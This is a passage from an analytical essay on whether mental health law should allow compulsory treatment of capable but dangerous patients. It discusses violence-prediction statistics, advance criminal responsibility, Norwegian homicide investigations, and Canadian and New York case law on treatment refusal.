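Jabat, Redlich Bossy and colleagues (2025), in *Capacity to Give Informed Consent in Patients with Severe Mental Disorder*, found a larger gap in Zurich. Forensic inpatients understood consent information less well than other inpatients, and diagnosis and severity of illness did not fully explain the difference. But the test measured how well people understand written consent information, which is a narrower ability than the one the law requires. Marazia's study is closer to the legal question.

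In the New Zealand study, only three participants (2.8%) had capacity and refused treatment. That is reassuring for supporters of fusion, but refusing treatment could delay a participant's release. More might refuse if the law gave them a right to do so without that risk. The researchers thought that a few patients who have capacity and refuse treatment could make it hard for forensic services to provide safe and effective care.

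Many of the patients who lacked capacity in the New Zealand sample did so because they did not appreciate that their disorder might make them more dangerous to others. The number of dangerous patients who have capacity therefore also depends on whether the law treats harm to others as relevant information when capacity is assessed.

### How much serious violence involves severe mental illness

Estimates differ partly because they count different things. In England, 6% of people who committed a homicide between 2005 and 2015 had schizophrenia, an average of 32 a year, according to figures Szmukler cites. In 2004, people with schizophrenia, a delusional disorder or a mood disorder who had been in contact with mental health services in the previous year committed 1.6% of all serious violent offences in England and Wales.

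Norway's figure is much higher. Its national criminal investigation service found that people with severe mental illness made up 30% of the 495 perpetrators of homicide or attempted homicide between 2014 and 2021. Unlike the English figure, this one includes attempts. It also covers severe mental illness in general and relies on court-ordered psychiatric examinations, which may identify illnesses that no health service had recorded. The expert committee criticised how the police used these numbers to compare years, but accepted that the 30% was significant. Most of these perpetrators were already known to mental health services.

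In *Homicide and mental illness*, Hradilova Selin (2020) used Swedish registers of psychiatric care and medication to study about 800 homicide perpetrators, concentrating on the year before the killing. Earlier work by the Swedish National Council for Crime Prevention, which also produced this study, had found signs of mental illness more often in killings within families than in those linked to organised crime. Relatives may therefore face more of the risk than strangers like the man Mr A attacked.

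Alcohol and drugs are involved in a large part of this violence. Among the English homicide perpetrators with schizophrenia, 88% had a history of alcohol or drug misuse. A meta-analysis that Szmukler cites found that people with schizophrenia who misused substances were no more likely to commit a violent offence than other people who misused them. Population studies find that severe mental illness without substance misuse or antisocial personality disorder raises the risk of violence modestly, if at all. These findings strengthen the comparison with the violent drinker, because much of what makes some patients dangerous is substance misuse, which they share with him.

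Illness still plays a part in some cases. About 36% of the English perpetrators with schizophrenia, or 11 or 12 people a year, had an abnormal mental state at the time. Many of them would probably have lacked capacity, and a capacity-only law would have allowed doctors to treat them if anyone had seen them in time. However, 39% of the perpetrators were unknown to mental health services, so no law that relies on a clinician's judgement would have helped. A risk exception could have prevented only killings by people who were known to services, had capacity, refused care and seemed dangerous beforehand. The English figures do not show how many there were, but a dozen or so a year would be a high estimate. An exception might prevent more non-fatal assaults, which are far more common.

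### Why rare violence is hard to predict

A law that lets the state detain people for being dangerous depends on someone identifying who is dangerous. Two measures describe how well a tool or clinician does this. Sensitivity is the share flagged among people who will be violent, and specificity is the share not flagged among people who will not be. The share of flags that are correct also depends on the base rate, which is the share of the whole group who will be violent.

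If 1% of 10,000 people will be violent within a year, a tool with 70% sensitivity and 70% specificity will flag 70 of the 100 people who will be violent. It will also wrongly flag 30% of the other 9,900, or 2,970 people. If the state detained everyone flagged, it would hold about 42 people unnecessarily for each person who would have been violent, and 30 of the 100 violent people would still be free.

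The general formula for the share of flagged people who will be violent is:

(sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Here that is 0.007 ÷ (0.007 + 0.297), or 2.3%. Keeping the tool the same and changing only the group gives very different results:

| Base rate | Violent people flagged | Others flagged | Flagged for each violent person | Violent people missed |
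|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 | 2,970 | 43 | 30 |
| 10% | 700 | 2,700 | 5 | 300 |
| 30% | 2,100 | 2,100 | 2 | 900 |

Killings are much rarer than violence in general. A figure of 32 perpetrators a year in England implies that roughly one person with schizophrenia in 10,000 kills somebody in a given year. At that rate, the same tool would flag about 4,300 people for each killer. An inquiry after a homicide can therefore find warning signs in a patient's notes that would not have helped to pick him out in advance, because thousands of other patients have similar notes.

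Predicting violence helps prevent it only if detention or treatment works. Seena Fazel's Swedish study found a 45% difference in violent crime associated with antipsychotics. Even if the drugs caused all of that difference and compulsory treatment worked equally well, doctors would have to treat about 96 flagged people to prevent one from being violent at a 1% base rate of violence, and about 11 at a 10% base rate. About one in five people with schizophrenia do not respond to antipsychotics, according to a study that the Norwegian committee cites.

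### How accurate the tools are

Real tools do somewhat better than this imaginary one, but they have the same problem. Fazel's group built the Oxford Mental Illness and Violence tool (OxMIV) from Swedish registers covering about 75,000 people with schizophrenia-spectrum or bipolar disorders, and published it in 2017. It uses 16 facts that services often already hold, such as age, sex, past violent crime and drug misuse, to estimate the chance of a violent offence within a year.

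The group then tested OxMIV on patients whose data it had not used to build the tool. With the cut-off set at a 5% chance of violent offending, OxMIV flagged a little over 60% of the patients who went on to commit a violent offence and about 6% of those who did not. Only about 11% of the patients it flagged committed a violent offence, because only a little over 1% of all the patients did. More than 99% of those it did not flag committed no violent offence. The tool is therefore much better at identifying patients who need no special attention than patients whom it would be fair to detain.

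The HCR-20, which forensic services use widely, relies on an assessor's judgement. The assessor considers 20 items, ten about the person's past, five about present condition and five about future circumstances, and then judges the risk. The judgement is meant to lead to a plan for managing that risk, as well as to predict violence.

A 2012 *BMJ* review by Fazel and colleagues covered tests of the HCR-20 and other risk tools on 73 samples, with nearly 25,000 people in total. The typical tool for predicting violence ranked a violent person above a non-violent one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the median sample, 41% of the people judged to be at moderate or high risk later committed a violent offence, so the state would have had to detain about two people to prevent one from offending. Of those judged to be at low risk, 91% did not commit a violent offence.

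These results look far better than OxMIV's 11%, but the difference comes mainly from the group studied and the length of the follow-up, as in the table. The samples consisted largely of prisoners and forensic patients, followed for about four years on average, and nearly a quarter of them offended again. It would be a mistake to apply the 41% to ordinary psychiatric patients who have never hurt anyone.

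### What the numbers mean for each answer

Defenders of risk-based law reply that clinicians assess a particular person, often one with a known history, rather than screening 10,000 strangers, so the right base rate is the one for similar people. This is a good reply in Mr A's case. He attacked a stranger the last time he stopped his medication and plans to stop it again, so he belongs to a group with a far higher rate of violence than 1%.

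But nobody has measured the rate in that group, and the risk that matters for the law is smaller than it first appears. Suppose Mr A has a 60% chance of relapsing within a year without medication, and one relapse in five leads to an assault. His risk of committing an assault is then 12%. If in half of those cases he would lose capacity and be noticed in time, a capacity-only law could prevent those assaults. A risk exception would be needed only for the other 6%. These figures are invented, and the true ones could be much higher or lower, but any estimate for Mr A has to follow the same steps.

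The reply is weaker in an emergency, when the clinician often knows little about the patient. More than half of Norway's compulsory admissions come through out-of-hours emergency clinics. When a research centre surveyed 829 general practitioners for the expert committee in April 2023, over half said that when they referred patients for compulsory admission, they did not usually know them well. The hospital must then decide within 24 hours. The committee thought that threats or agitation around the time of admission could justify a finding of immediate danger, but that a fuller assessment often needed information from relatives, the police and other services.

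Supporters of a strict capacity-only rule can argue that, because violence is hard to predict, a broad power over capable patients would mostly fall on people who would never have hurt anyone. They can also point to the small number of capable, dangerous refusers in the hospital studies, which suggests that the rule would reduce public safety less than its critics fear. Critics can use the same small number to argue that a power limited to these patients would take liberty from very few people. Either choice harms fewer people when the group is small, but the harm to each victim or detainee is the same.

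The arithmetic favours limiting a risk exception to people who have been violent before, because past violence raises the base rate more reliably than a diagnosis does. The Richardson Committee's test of "substantial risk of serious harm" does not specify a probability. A tribunal could reasonably treat a 10% risk of a serious assault as substantial, and would then be approving compulsion for a group in which nine out of ten people would not commit one. However, requiring past violence would exclude people with no record of violence before their first serious act, and it would exclude Mr B if the tribunal could consider only his threats.

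Slobogin's general power, with its threshold of perhaps 50%, faces the same difficulty. A tool with 70% sensitivity and 70% specificity reaches that level only if at least 30% of the people assessed would be violent. Even the tools in the *BMJ* review, used mostly on people who had already offended, fell short of it in the median sample. Applied strictly, his rule would detain few people without a serious record. It would be fairer, though, because it would treat psychiatric patients and violent drinkers with several convictions alike, and the drinkers may well have a higher base rate of violence than most patients.

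Counting danger to others within the capacity test still requires predicting violence, even though the assessor tests only what the patient understands. With a sliding scale, the assessor has to estimate the danger before deciding how much understanding to require. If the estimate is too high, a harmless patient has to pass a harder test.

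## Whether the criminal law reaches the people left to it

If nobody can predict violence well enough to justify detaining people who have capacity, the criminal law has to deal with the few who become violent. Supporters of the strict capacity-only rule assume that the criminal law will do so. That seems a safe assumption for Mr B, since he knows what he is doing and no insanity rule would excuse him. It is less safe for Mr A, who could refuse treatment in April because he has capacity, then attack someone in June and escape punishment because he was psychotic at the time.

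### Why a person can have capacity and still be excused

In *Between Punishment and Care* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Hartvigsson describes the problem as a clash between three claims that are each hard to reject: some people who commit crimes under the influence of a mental disorder should not bear criminal responsibility, some people with a mental disorder have a right to refuse psychiatric treatment, and some are a threat to others. If all three are true of the same person, the courts cannot punish him and, under a capacity-only law, doctors cannot treat him against his will.

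Someone whose mental illness excuses a stabbing may still be able to decide about treatment, because the tests for criminal responsibility and decision-making capacity concern different decisions. A man with a compulsive disorder may understand his condition and weigh up therapy sensibly, yet be unable to resist the compulsion, and some American states excuse people who cannot control their conduct. The tests also apply at different times, since a patient may refuse treatment weeks before an assault or months after it.

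The English insanity rule, which dates from Daniel M'Naghten's case in 1843, excuses a defendant if a disease of the mind left him unaware of what he was doing or that it was wrong. Unlike the capacity test, it does not depend on whether he could use or weigh information. Norwegian law was broader. According to *Tilregnelighet og utilregnelighet* ("Sanity and insanity"), the wording in force before a later revision excused anyone who was psychotic at the time of the act.

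The number of people who fall between the two systems therefore depends partly on how readily the insanity rule excuses people. According to figures Hartvigsson cites, English courts excused only 223 people on grounds of insanity between 2002 and 2011, about 22 a year, mostly for violent offences such as assault, attempted murder and arson. The figures leave out anyone whom prosecutors never brought to trial. Hartvigsson knew of no study that had tested whether people excused in this way had the capacity to decide about their treatment.

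At least one man in Norway seems to have been in this position. He killed a 16-year-old girl in 2012, and a court sent him to compulsory psychiatric care instead of prison. *065* (Fossheim, Fjelltveit and Braaten, 2024), the method report for an investigation by the Norwegian broadcaster TV 2, describes a hearing about him in August 2023. His doctor and two court experts thought he probably had capacity, and the doctor said the hospital would probably have discharged him by then without the court order. The judges thought the greatest danger was that he might stop taking his medication. They kept the order in place, which he also wanted. A few weeks later the hospital formally decided that he lacked capacity. Under a capacity-only law with no exception for offenders, his right to refuse the drugs would have depended on which view of his capacity prevailed.

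### Making people answer for refusing treatment

Hartvigsson would let such people refuse treatment but hold them criminally responsible for what they do as a result. This idea, "advance criminal responsibility", extends a rule that most legal systems already have in some form. A man who takes a drug to make himself more violent cannot use the drug as an excuse, and usually neither can a man who takes it for pleasure knowing the risks. If a stranger spikes a woman's drink and she lashes out, she does have an excuse, because she did not cause her condition.

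For a person with a mental disorder, the rule would work like this:

1. The person has a disorder that could excuse a crime, and knows about it and its risks.
2. Doctors offer treatment that would help, and the person refuses it while meeting the standards for both capacity and criminal responsibility.
3. If the person later commits a crime because of the disorder, the court treats them as responsible, even if they were psychotic at the time.

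Someone who commits a crime in a first episode of illness would keep the excuse, because they had no treatment to refuse. Anyone who refused treatment and later accepted it would be free of the added responsibility from then on, and anyone who stopped treatment would take it on. The state would have to make care affordable and easy to get, since otherwise refusing it would not be a real choice. Hartvigsson compares the illness to lightning striking a house, which is bad luck, and refusing care to the owner's choice not to insure it.

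Mr A fits the scheme closely, because he knows what a relapse could lead to. If he refused his tablets, relapsed and hit another stranger, a court could convict him as if he had been well. Hartvigsson accepts that side effects can be a good reason to refuse and that the choice would be hard, but thinks the patient should make it. Leaving the choice to the patient avoids the forced treatment in Szmukler's exceptional hospital order. Hartvigsson also criticises that order for ending when the equivalent sentence would, even if the person still needs care.

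The comparison with drink and drugs is the weakest part of the argument. A drinker brings on his condition by drinking, whereas Mr A's illness returns if he does nothing. Staying sober is also easier for most people than taking a drug with serious side effects every day for years. And the law does not always hold drunk people fully responsible. In England, drunkenness can reduce murder to manslaughter if the defendant did not form the intent to kill or cause serious harm, so the analogy would not support convicting Mr A of murder if his next victim died.

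Another question is how much risk a patient must foresee. Hartvigsson suggests that a very low level is enough and points to people with epilepsy, who may not drive until they have been free of seizures for some time. But losing a licence is less serious than the years in prison that could follow a conviction for a violent crime. A patient with no history of violence also has little reason to expect that refusing treatment will lead to a killing. Limiting the rule to people with a violent past would meet this objection, but it would excuse some people whose own symptoms had given them ample warning.

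Hartvigsson acknowledges that diagnoses change and that many offenders have several disorders at once, so a court might struggle to show that the illness for which the person had refused care led to the crime. Looking at symptoms instead of diagnoses might help, but Hartvigsson leaves that choice to further research.

Even if courts could apply the rule reliably, it would do little to prevent violence. The prospect of prison might persuade Mr A to take his tablets while he is well, but it would not stop him once he was psychotic. It might also encourage people to avoid psychiatrists, since someone who has never been diagnosed has not refused treatment. The rule also depends on hospitals judging correctly, when a patient refuses treatment, whether he has the capacity to decide, and it is doubtful that the hospital did so in the best-known Norwegian case.

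### The Kongsberg killings

On 13 October 2021 a man killed five people and tried to kill eleven others in Kongsberg, a town in southern Norway. A court sent him to compulsory psychiatric care the following year. Norway's healthcare investigation board, Ukom, examined his care before the attack and refers to him as Ole. The summary in Ukom's *Healthcare for Individuals with Severe Mental Illness and Risk of Violence* describes him as "too ill for legal punishment and too well for compulsory mental health care".

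Ole was diagnosed with severe mental illness in 2005. According to Ukom's *Historien* (2023) ("The history"), doctors admitted him by force in 2019 after he threatened to kill staff in two shops. He did not want medication and left after ten days with a referral for outpatient care, which he then declined. Ukom's *Våre funn* (2023) ("Our findings") reports that Ole told staff he was well, did not understand why he was in hospital and seemed to be hiding his symptoms. The hospital nevertheless judged that he had capacity. It assessed his risk of violence as low but likely to rise if he became psychotic, and discharged him without a plan for managing that risk.

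Norway's danger exception could have let the hospital keep Ole even if he had capacity. Before discharging him, a clinician called the police to ask how seriously they took his threats. The police thought his illness had caused the threats and that he was not criminally responsible. Staff wrote in his notes that he did not meet the danger criterion, but Ukom found it hard to see how they had reached that conclusion. Staff knew about the shop threats and a restraining order protecting his parents. They did not have an up-to-date picture of his other violence, and they had not spoken to his parents, who had experienced some of it. The parents had a legal right to give their views on his detention, but Ole did not want the hospital to contact them.

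Ukom concluded that doctors need to assess danger at admission, even when a lack of capacity alone would justify admitting the patient, because otherwise they have no ground for holding him once he regains capacity.

After his discharge Ole cut himself off from health services, while his contact with the police increased. The police dropped several cases against him, and sometimes did not open one, because they assumed he was not criminally responsible. Early in 2020 a forensic expert told them that he was psychotic and did not recognise that he was ill. Ukom found that this opinion never reached the health services. Later that year officers took him to an emergency clinic, where the doctor saw no grounds for a compulsory examination. While he was there, the police seized weapons from his home, a fact that might have affected the doctor's decision. Ukom thought the confidentiality rules allowed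 more sharing of information than many clinicians believed.

The forensic psychiatrist Randi Rosenqvist told Ukom that nobody is both too ill for punishment and too well for treatment, so at least one of the two assessments must be wrong. This is not true in general, because a person can lack responsibility for one act and have capacity for another decision at another time. But she may well be right about Ole. A man who is certain that he is not ill cannot easily weigh the risks of going untreated, and a more thorough assessment in 2019 might have found that he lacked capacity. Doctors could then have treated him even under a capacity-only law. If he did have capacity, only the danger criterion could have kept him in hospital, and a strict capacity-only law would not include that criterion.

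His case is also a hard test for advance criminal responsibility. If a court had relied on the hospital's finding of capacity, it might have convicted Ole of five murders because he had refused treatment for an illness he did not believe he had. A court that examined what he had understood would probably have excused him, so the proposal would have made no difference. The hospital and the outpatient clinic also disagreed about which psychotic illness he had.

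The county governor, who supervises health services locally, had concluded that both the hospital services and the municipality had given Ole adequate care. But the governor assessed each service separately and did not hear from Ole or his parents. Ukom found that responsibility for protecting the public was split among the municipality, the health services and the police, and that none of them had overall responsibility for patients like him. People it interviewed said that some of these patients got the treatment they needed only after committing an offence and coming before a court.

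### A charge that prosecutors dropped

Ukom's earlier investigation, *What can we learn after a homicide committed in a psychotic state?*, looked at a man it called Frank, who killed a stranger in a public place. Frank had been in and out of psychiatric care since 1991, misused drugs heavily and had 22 convictions, some for violence, robbery and threats. His family doctor had written that he was indisputably dangerous.

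According to Ukom's *Hendelsesforløp* (2021) ("Course of events"), the police arrested Frank for serious violence about a year and a half before the killing. Two forensic experts concluded that he had been psychotic during the violence and was still psychotic in prison, and recommended compulsory care. The court moved him from prison to a secure ward while he awaited trial, and the ward gave him high doses of an antipsychotic. Just before Christmas the state prosecutor dropped the case for lack of evidence, which ended the court's power to hold him. He declined the hospital's offer of a voluntary stay. Its staff thought he was too unwell to cope with everyday life but not ill enough for compulsory care. They discharged him with no plan for further psychiatric care, just over a year before the killing.

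The prosecutor would presumably have dropped the charge against anyone on the same evidence. Lack of responsibility was not the reason it failed, as it was in Ole's case. It is also doubtful that Frank had capacity, since he still had psychotic ideas when he left and later told the board that he had been psychotic throughout his stay.

The hospital could have considered keeping Frank under the ordinary mental health law. But Ukom's *Voldsrisiko-vurdering av pasienter i varetektssurrogat* (2021) ("Violence risk assessment of patients held in hospital instead of on remand") found no violence risk assessment in the hospital's records, and no assessment of whether he would endanger others without treatment. The senior doctor explained that Frank had calmed down and was not threatening anyone on the ward, which is weak evidence of how he would behave outside the hospital without supervision or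 medication. A junior doctor said an assessment would have shown that he could become very dangerous.

The two court experts had already written a detailed forensic report. Hospitals do not receive these reports automatically, but Ukom's *Det psykiske helsevernets bruk av rettspsykiatriske erklæringer* (2021) ("Mental health services' use of forensic psychiatric reports") points out that they can ask the police for them. The police could also have asked for a compulsory admission. Ukom recommended that they do this more often, because a request gives them the right to information about the patient and to appeal against a discharge.

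Norwegian law already had a danger criterion when Ole left hospital, and the main failure in both cases was that nobody assessed danger properly. Adding a similar exception to a capacity-only law would not prevent such killings unless hospitals also had the information needed to apply it. The board selected both cases because they ended in killings, so the warning signs may look clearer than they were at the time.

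### How often cases are dropped

Norwegian police use code 065 when they drop a case because there are clear signs that the suspect was not criminally responsible. Fossheim and colleagues found no limit on how many cases the police could drop against one person under this code, or on how serious the offences could be. Dropping a case did not necessarily lead to treatment. From court judgments and police records, they identified 54 people whom courts had sent to compulsory psychiatric care for killings between 2011 and 2020. The police had previously used the code to drop 212 offences against 19 of them. One man who stabbed a friend to death in 2013 had 74 earlier reports against him, all of which had been dropped.

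The team also asked for figures on violent offences other than killings. Between 2016 and 2022 the police used the code to drop 2,105 violent offences, about 300 a year. Of these, 38 involved grievous bodily harm. In a 2020 case, a man in Oslo threw a woman down a flight of stairs and she died. The police dropped the case because they judged him psychotic, and he was already in compulsory care.

These numbers show that mentally ill suspects often do not go to trial, but not that prosecution would have prevented the killings. The 19 killers are about a third of the 54, and we cannot tell from their history how many people with dropped cases never killed anyone.

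The police do not seem to be using the code carelessly to get rid of cases, either. State prosecutors inspected one of Norway's twelve police districts in 2024 and reviewed all 168 cases that it had dropped under the code in nine months. The cases involved 43 people, three of whom had more than ten each. Vestfold, Telemark og Buskerud statsadvokatembeter's *Rapport etter inspeksjon/tilsyn* (2024) ("Report after inspection") concluded that the police had generally handled them correctly. The code normally requires a full forensic examination, and the inspectors criticised a few cases in which officers had relied on a preliminary one or on undocumented information. They also warned the police not to assume that someone whom experts had once found not responsible would remain so.

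The code does not cover every dropped case. The police found ten others that they had dropped for insufficient evidence because they doubted the suspect's responsibility. They cannot separate such cases in their registers from others dropped for insufficient evidence, so national figures based on the code will be too low.

*Vold begått av personer med alvorlige psykiske lidelser* (2022) ("Violence committed by people with severe mental illness"), by Kripos, the national criminal investigation service, counted violent offences that led to court-ordered care or that the police dropped over doubts about responsibility. The total was 74% higher in 2016–2020 than in 2011–2015, while other violent offences rose by 17%. The faster rise could reflect more violence by people who are ill or greater readiness to question whether suspects were responsible. Of the people with severe mental illness who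 killed or tried to kill someone between 2014 and 2021, about a third had a long criminal history with several incidents of violence or threats, and 14% were unknown to the police.

### Better prosecution as the remedy

Supporters of a strict rule can reply that the police and prosecutors should use the criminal law more effectively before anyone widens the power to detain patients. Norwegian prosecutors have moved in this direction. The inspectors praised a project in Telemark in which police, municipalities and hospitals together follow people who worry them or who offend often. Participants sign a consent form so that the services can share information. If preventive help does not work, the police use the file they have built to ask a court for compulsory care.

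Courts can order such care for an offender who was not criminally responsible if there is a danger of further serious offences. A need for treatment is not enough (Mindestrømmen 2019, *Impending Danger*). Since 2016 courts have also been able to order up to three years of care for repeated offences that are harmful to society or particularly bothersome. Kilden and Hartberg (2026, *Årsrapport 2025*, "Annual report 2025") counted 424 people under court-ordered care at the end of 2025, 150% more than in 2016. Of these, 389 were under orders with no fixed end.

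The criminal courts are therefore reaching many more mentally ill offenders than they did a decade ago. But supporters of a strict capacity-only rule cannot easily cite this as a success, because the orders authorise compulsion for dangerousness, whether or not the person has capacity. A consistent capacity-only law would have to abolish the orders, treat them as an exception or replace them with something like Szmukler's supervision order.

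Prosecution has some of the same problems as detention. A better prosecution policy could not have helped in Frank's case unless there was more evidence to find. Ole's threats in the shops were serious enough in principle to bring him before a court two years before the killings. But the judges would have had to decide whether he was likely to commit another serious offence, and without his parents' account and his full police history, they might have reached the same conclusion as the hospital.

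Better prosecution would help most with Mr B. Without it, the police might treat his threats as a matter for doctors, while the doctors send him back to the police. Insisting on proper forensic evidence before dropping a case would prevent this. Better prosecution would do little for Mr A's next victim, because Mr A commits no new offence until he attacks.

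## Detention of people who may refuse treatment

Prosecution can put a dangerous person in a secure hospital, but it does not settle whether doctors may treat him there if he has capacity and refuses. Some legal systems allow detention because a person is dangerous but allow treatment without consent only if he lacks capacity. Northern Ireland's unused public protection order follows this rule, and Ontario, New York and Germany have applied versions of it for years. The rule seems a natural compromise for a legislature that wants to protect the public without forcing drugs on people who can decide for themselves. Whether it is a good one depends on what happens to the patients whom hospitals must hold but may not treat.

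### Starson v. Swayze

Scott Starson had worked as an electrical engineer and sales manager. He had no formal training in physics but wrote papers on it, including one on anti-gravity with a Stanford professor. From 1985, psychiatric hospitals in the United States and Canada admitted him many times, usually with a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. In 1998 he made death threats, and a court found him not criminally responsible on account of mental disorder, which is Canada's version of an insanity verdict. The Ontario Review Board, which decides where such people live and on what conditions, ordered a hospital to detain him for 12 months.

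Starson's doctors proposed antipsychotics and mood stabilisers, but he refused them because he thought earlier drugs had dulled his mind and stopped him working. The board could not order the treatment. Ontario's Health Care Consent Act 1996 governed consent, for psychiatric patients and everyone else. Under that Act, a patient has capacity if he can understand the relevant information and appreciate the reasonably foreseeable consequences of his decision. Starson's doctors thought he could not appreciate the consequences. The Consent and Capacity Board, a separate tribunal that reviews findings of incapacity, agreed, largely because it thought he was in "almost total" denial of his illness.

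Two Ontario courts overturned the tribunal's decision. In *Starson v. Swayze* (2003), six of the nine Supreme Court of Canada judges sided with Starson. They said he knew his brain did not work normally, though he would not call this an illness, and that he understood what the drugs were meant to do. The tribunal had no evidence that the drugs were likely to help him, and nobody at the hearing had asked him whether he understood that he might get worse without them. The majority also thought the tribunal had let its own view of his best interests influence its finding. They quoted an earlier judge's remark that the "right knowingly to be foolish is not unimportant".

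Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin and two colleagues dissented, pointing out that Starson had told his doctor he was defining the physics for a starship and had dismissed a longer hospital stay as a "hypothetical situation that will not occur". McLachlin took this as a further sign that he could not appreciate the consequences of refusing treatment.

The judges agreed on the principle but disagreed about the evidence. McLachlin accepted that a tribunal may not find a patient incapable merely because he rejects the diagnosis or because treatment would be good for him. No one in the case argued that doctors should be able to override a capable patient's refusal because he is dangerous to others.

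### What happened to Starson

*Treatment Delayed*, by Solomon, O'Reilly and colleagues, traces Starson's case through the public records. They work in law and psychiatry at the University of Western Ontario and want Ontario to give doctors wider powers. They found that he had taken these drugs before. Canadian courts can order up to 60 days of treatment to make a defendant fit for trial, and in 1998 a court used this power on Starson, who responded well enough to stand trial. After the trial, the state had no such power to medicate him so that he could be released.

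Soon after his victory in the Supreme Court, he applied for release. The review board refused because he still posed a significant threat to the public, and the Ontario Court of Appeal upheld its decision. By February 2005 he was emaciated, dehydrated and close to kidney failure. He had no son, but he believed that someone would torture his son if he ate or drank too much. His psychiatrist found that he lacked capacity, the tribunal agreed, and his mother consented to treatment on his behalf. By the time the injections began in May 2005, hospitals had held him for nearly seven years.

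By August he was eating, gaining weight and thinking more clearly. He moved into the community in July 2007, but he had to return to hospital that October and again in March 2008, the second time after he failed to report for his medication. The medication stopped in May 2008, after he again challenged the finding of incapacity. By September he was back in secure custody.

Starson plainly lost a great deal by refusing treatment, but it is harder to say how much sooner treatment would have freed him. Solomon and colleagues think he would probably have left hospital years earlier, but even with treatment he took 26 months to move out, and he did not stay out for long. His worst period also came after he had lost decision-making capacity, when a capacity-only law would have allowed doctors to treat him.

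### Old refusals and slow appeals in Ontario

Starson was one of six Ontario patients whom Solomon and colleagues identified from court cases between 1990 and 2005. The courts had either overturned a finding of incapacity or ruled on a related question, such as whether an earlier refusal still counted. The histories of the other five, up to about 2008, were:

| Patient | What prevented treatment | While untreated | Later |
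|---|---|---|---|
| Sevels | His official guardian followed an earlier refusal | 65 months in hospital, at least 13 of them in seclusion; he seriously injured a member of staff | Treated in 1997, left hospital in 2003 |
| Reid | A refusal from 1982 | Became violent; staff secluded him 19 times in 1995 | Improved on medication, had his own flat by 2004 |
| Gallagher | An earlier refusal | About six years of severe psychosis, with threats and assaults | Treated in 1997, later allowed to live in a group home |
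| Conway | A long series of legal challenges | Over 25 years of detention, with repeated seclusion and forced sedation | Still detained in 2008 |
| Neto | A court found that she had capacity | Had left hospital before the court ruled | Agreed to take lithium for a time |

Reid's history is the most informative because it includes periods on and off the drugs. He improved when a tribunal authorised treatment in 1989. In 1991 the Court of Appeal ruled that his earlier refusal had to be taken into account, and he stopped taking the drugs. He stayed fairly well for about nine months, then relapsed and became violent. When treatment resumed several years later, he improved again. This is good evidence that the medication helped Reid, but six cases that reached the courts cannot show how long untreated patients usually stay in hospital. The study also reports individual incidents, not rates, so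 it cannot show how much more violent such patients are than others.

The table is also weaker evidence against the split than it appears. Only Starson and Neto won rulings that they had capacity when they were assessed. The main obstacle to treating Sevels, Reid and Gallagher was a past refusal. In Ontario, anyone who decides for an incapable patient must follow a wish the patient expressed while capable, if it applies to the circumstances. A spoken remark is enough, and the patient need not have known much about the treatment. An old refusal that nobody successfully challenged will usually count too.

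Appeals are the other obstacle. Even after the tribunal confirms that a patient lacks capacity, doctors generally cannot start treatment until any court appeal is over. At two Ontario hospitals in the 1990s, patients who went only to the tribunal waited an average of 25 days for treatment, while those who also went to court and were eventually treated waited 253 days. TheCourt.ca's *"King of Canada" Challenges the Constitutionality of the Health Care Consent Act* describes a man whom a psychiatrist found incapable in 1998, after he had threatened a judge. He did not exhaust his appeals until 2005. Appeals can still take many months. In *Julius v. Klukach* (2025), the Ontario Superior Court of Justice gave its reasons nearly ten months after the tribunal had found that a patient lacked the capacity to refuse antipsychotics.

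A legislature could keep the split without either rule. Solomon and colleagues proposed letting doctors treat a patient during a court appeal once the tribunal had confirmed incapacity. They would recognise an advance refusal only if it was in writing and a professional had certified that the person was competent and understood the consequences. They also proposed letting doctors override such a refusal if following it would seriously endanger the patient's health, and pointed to Manitoba and Nova Scotia, where danger to another person's health is also a ground for doing so. None of these changes would let doctors override a current refusal by a patient who has capacity, so even strong critics of Ontario's law kept the central part of the split. British Columbia goes much further and lets doctors treat any involuntary patient against his will.

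### Rivers v. Katz and the outcome of hearings

New York arrived at a similar rule through the courts. In *Rivers v. Katz* (1986), a case about three involuntary patients at the Harlem Valley Psychiatric Center, the state argued that a judge who commits someone to hospital has implicitly found that person unable to decide about treatment. The New York Court of Appeals rejected this, holding that neither mental illness nor commitment is enough on its own to show that a patient cannot understand the consequences of refusing medication.

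Outside an emergency, a New York hospital must now ask a judge for permission to medicate a patient who refuses. As the New York Courts' *Matter of Guttmacher (J.W.)* explains, the state must prove two things by clear and convincing evidence:

- The patient lacks the capacity to make a reasoned decision about the proposed treatment.
- The treatment is narrowly tailored to the patient's liberty interest, taking account of his best interests, the likely benefits, the side effects and any less intrusive alternative.

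The second condition matters because a finding of incapacity does not entitle the hospital to use whatever drug it prefers. In one petition in New York Courts records, a patient called K. R. was taking nearly everything his doctors prescribed and objected only to clozapine, which can cause drooling and a drop in white blood cells. A judge hearing such a case has to consider the disputed drug and its alternatives as well as whether the patient is ill.

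Early results suggest that patients seldom won. *Medicine court, II* (DeLand and Borenstein, 1990) covers the first hearings at New York's largest forensic psychiatric hospital, in 1986–87. Judges decided 15 cases, and in every one they found the patient incompetent and approved the treatment plan. In Ontario, patients at the two hospitals in the earlier study made 334 applications to tribunals against findings of incapacity between 1990 and 1999, and only five (1.5%) succeeded. Courts upheld the finding in all eight appeals they heard.

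These numbers may reflect doctors applying for permission only when a patient clearly cannot decide. In the London study, 15% of detained patients had capacity, but New York's figures would leave out anyone whom doctors had already recognised as capable. The numbers may instead reflect judges and tribunals deferring to doctors. *Rivers in practice*, by McKinnon, Cournos and Stanley, lends some support to this second explanation. It examined 42 capacity assessments by psychiatrists at a large state hospital in New York City and found that many were incomplete and few addressed the treatment decision at all, yet most concluded that the patient lacked capacity. The paper suggested that the psychiatrists may have thought the patients' illnesses so grave that assessing capacity was irrelevant.

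Judges sometimes reject a hospital's application. In one appeal published by FindLaw, the trial judge had done so because the hospital had not proved that the patient lacked capacity. The prospect of a hearing may also change what happens before a case reaches court. Ciccone found that after *Rivers* fewer patients refused consistently, but refusals took longer to resolve. Doctors may have negotiated more, or patients may have stopped refusing because they expected to lose. Only the first would be a gain for patients, and it is not possible to tell from the rates alone which happened.

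These figures show how often the law lets doctors treat someone who objects, but not how many capable patients remain in hospital without treatment, because a doctor who accepts a refusal has no reason to start proceedings.

### The German decisions

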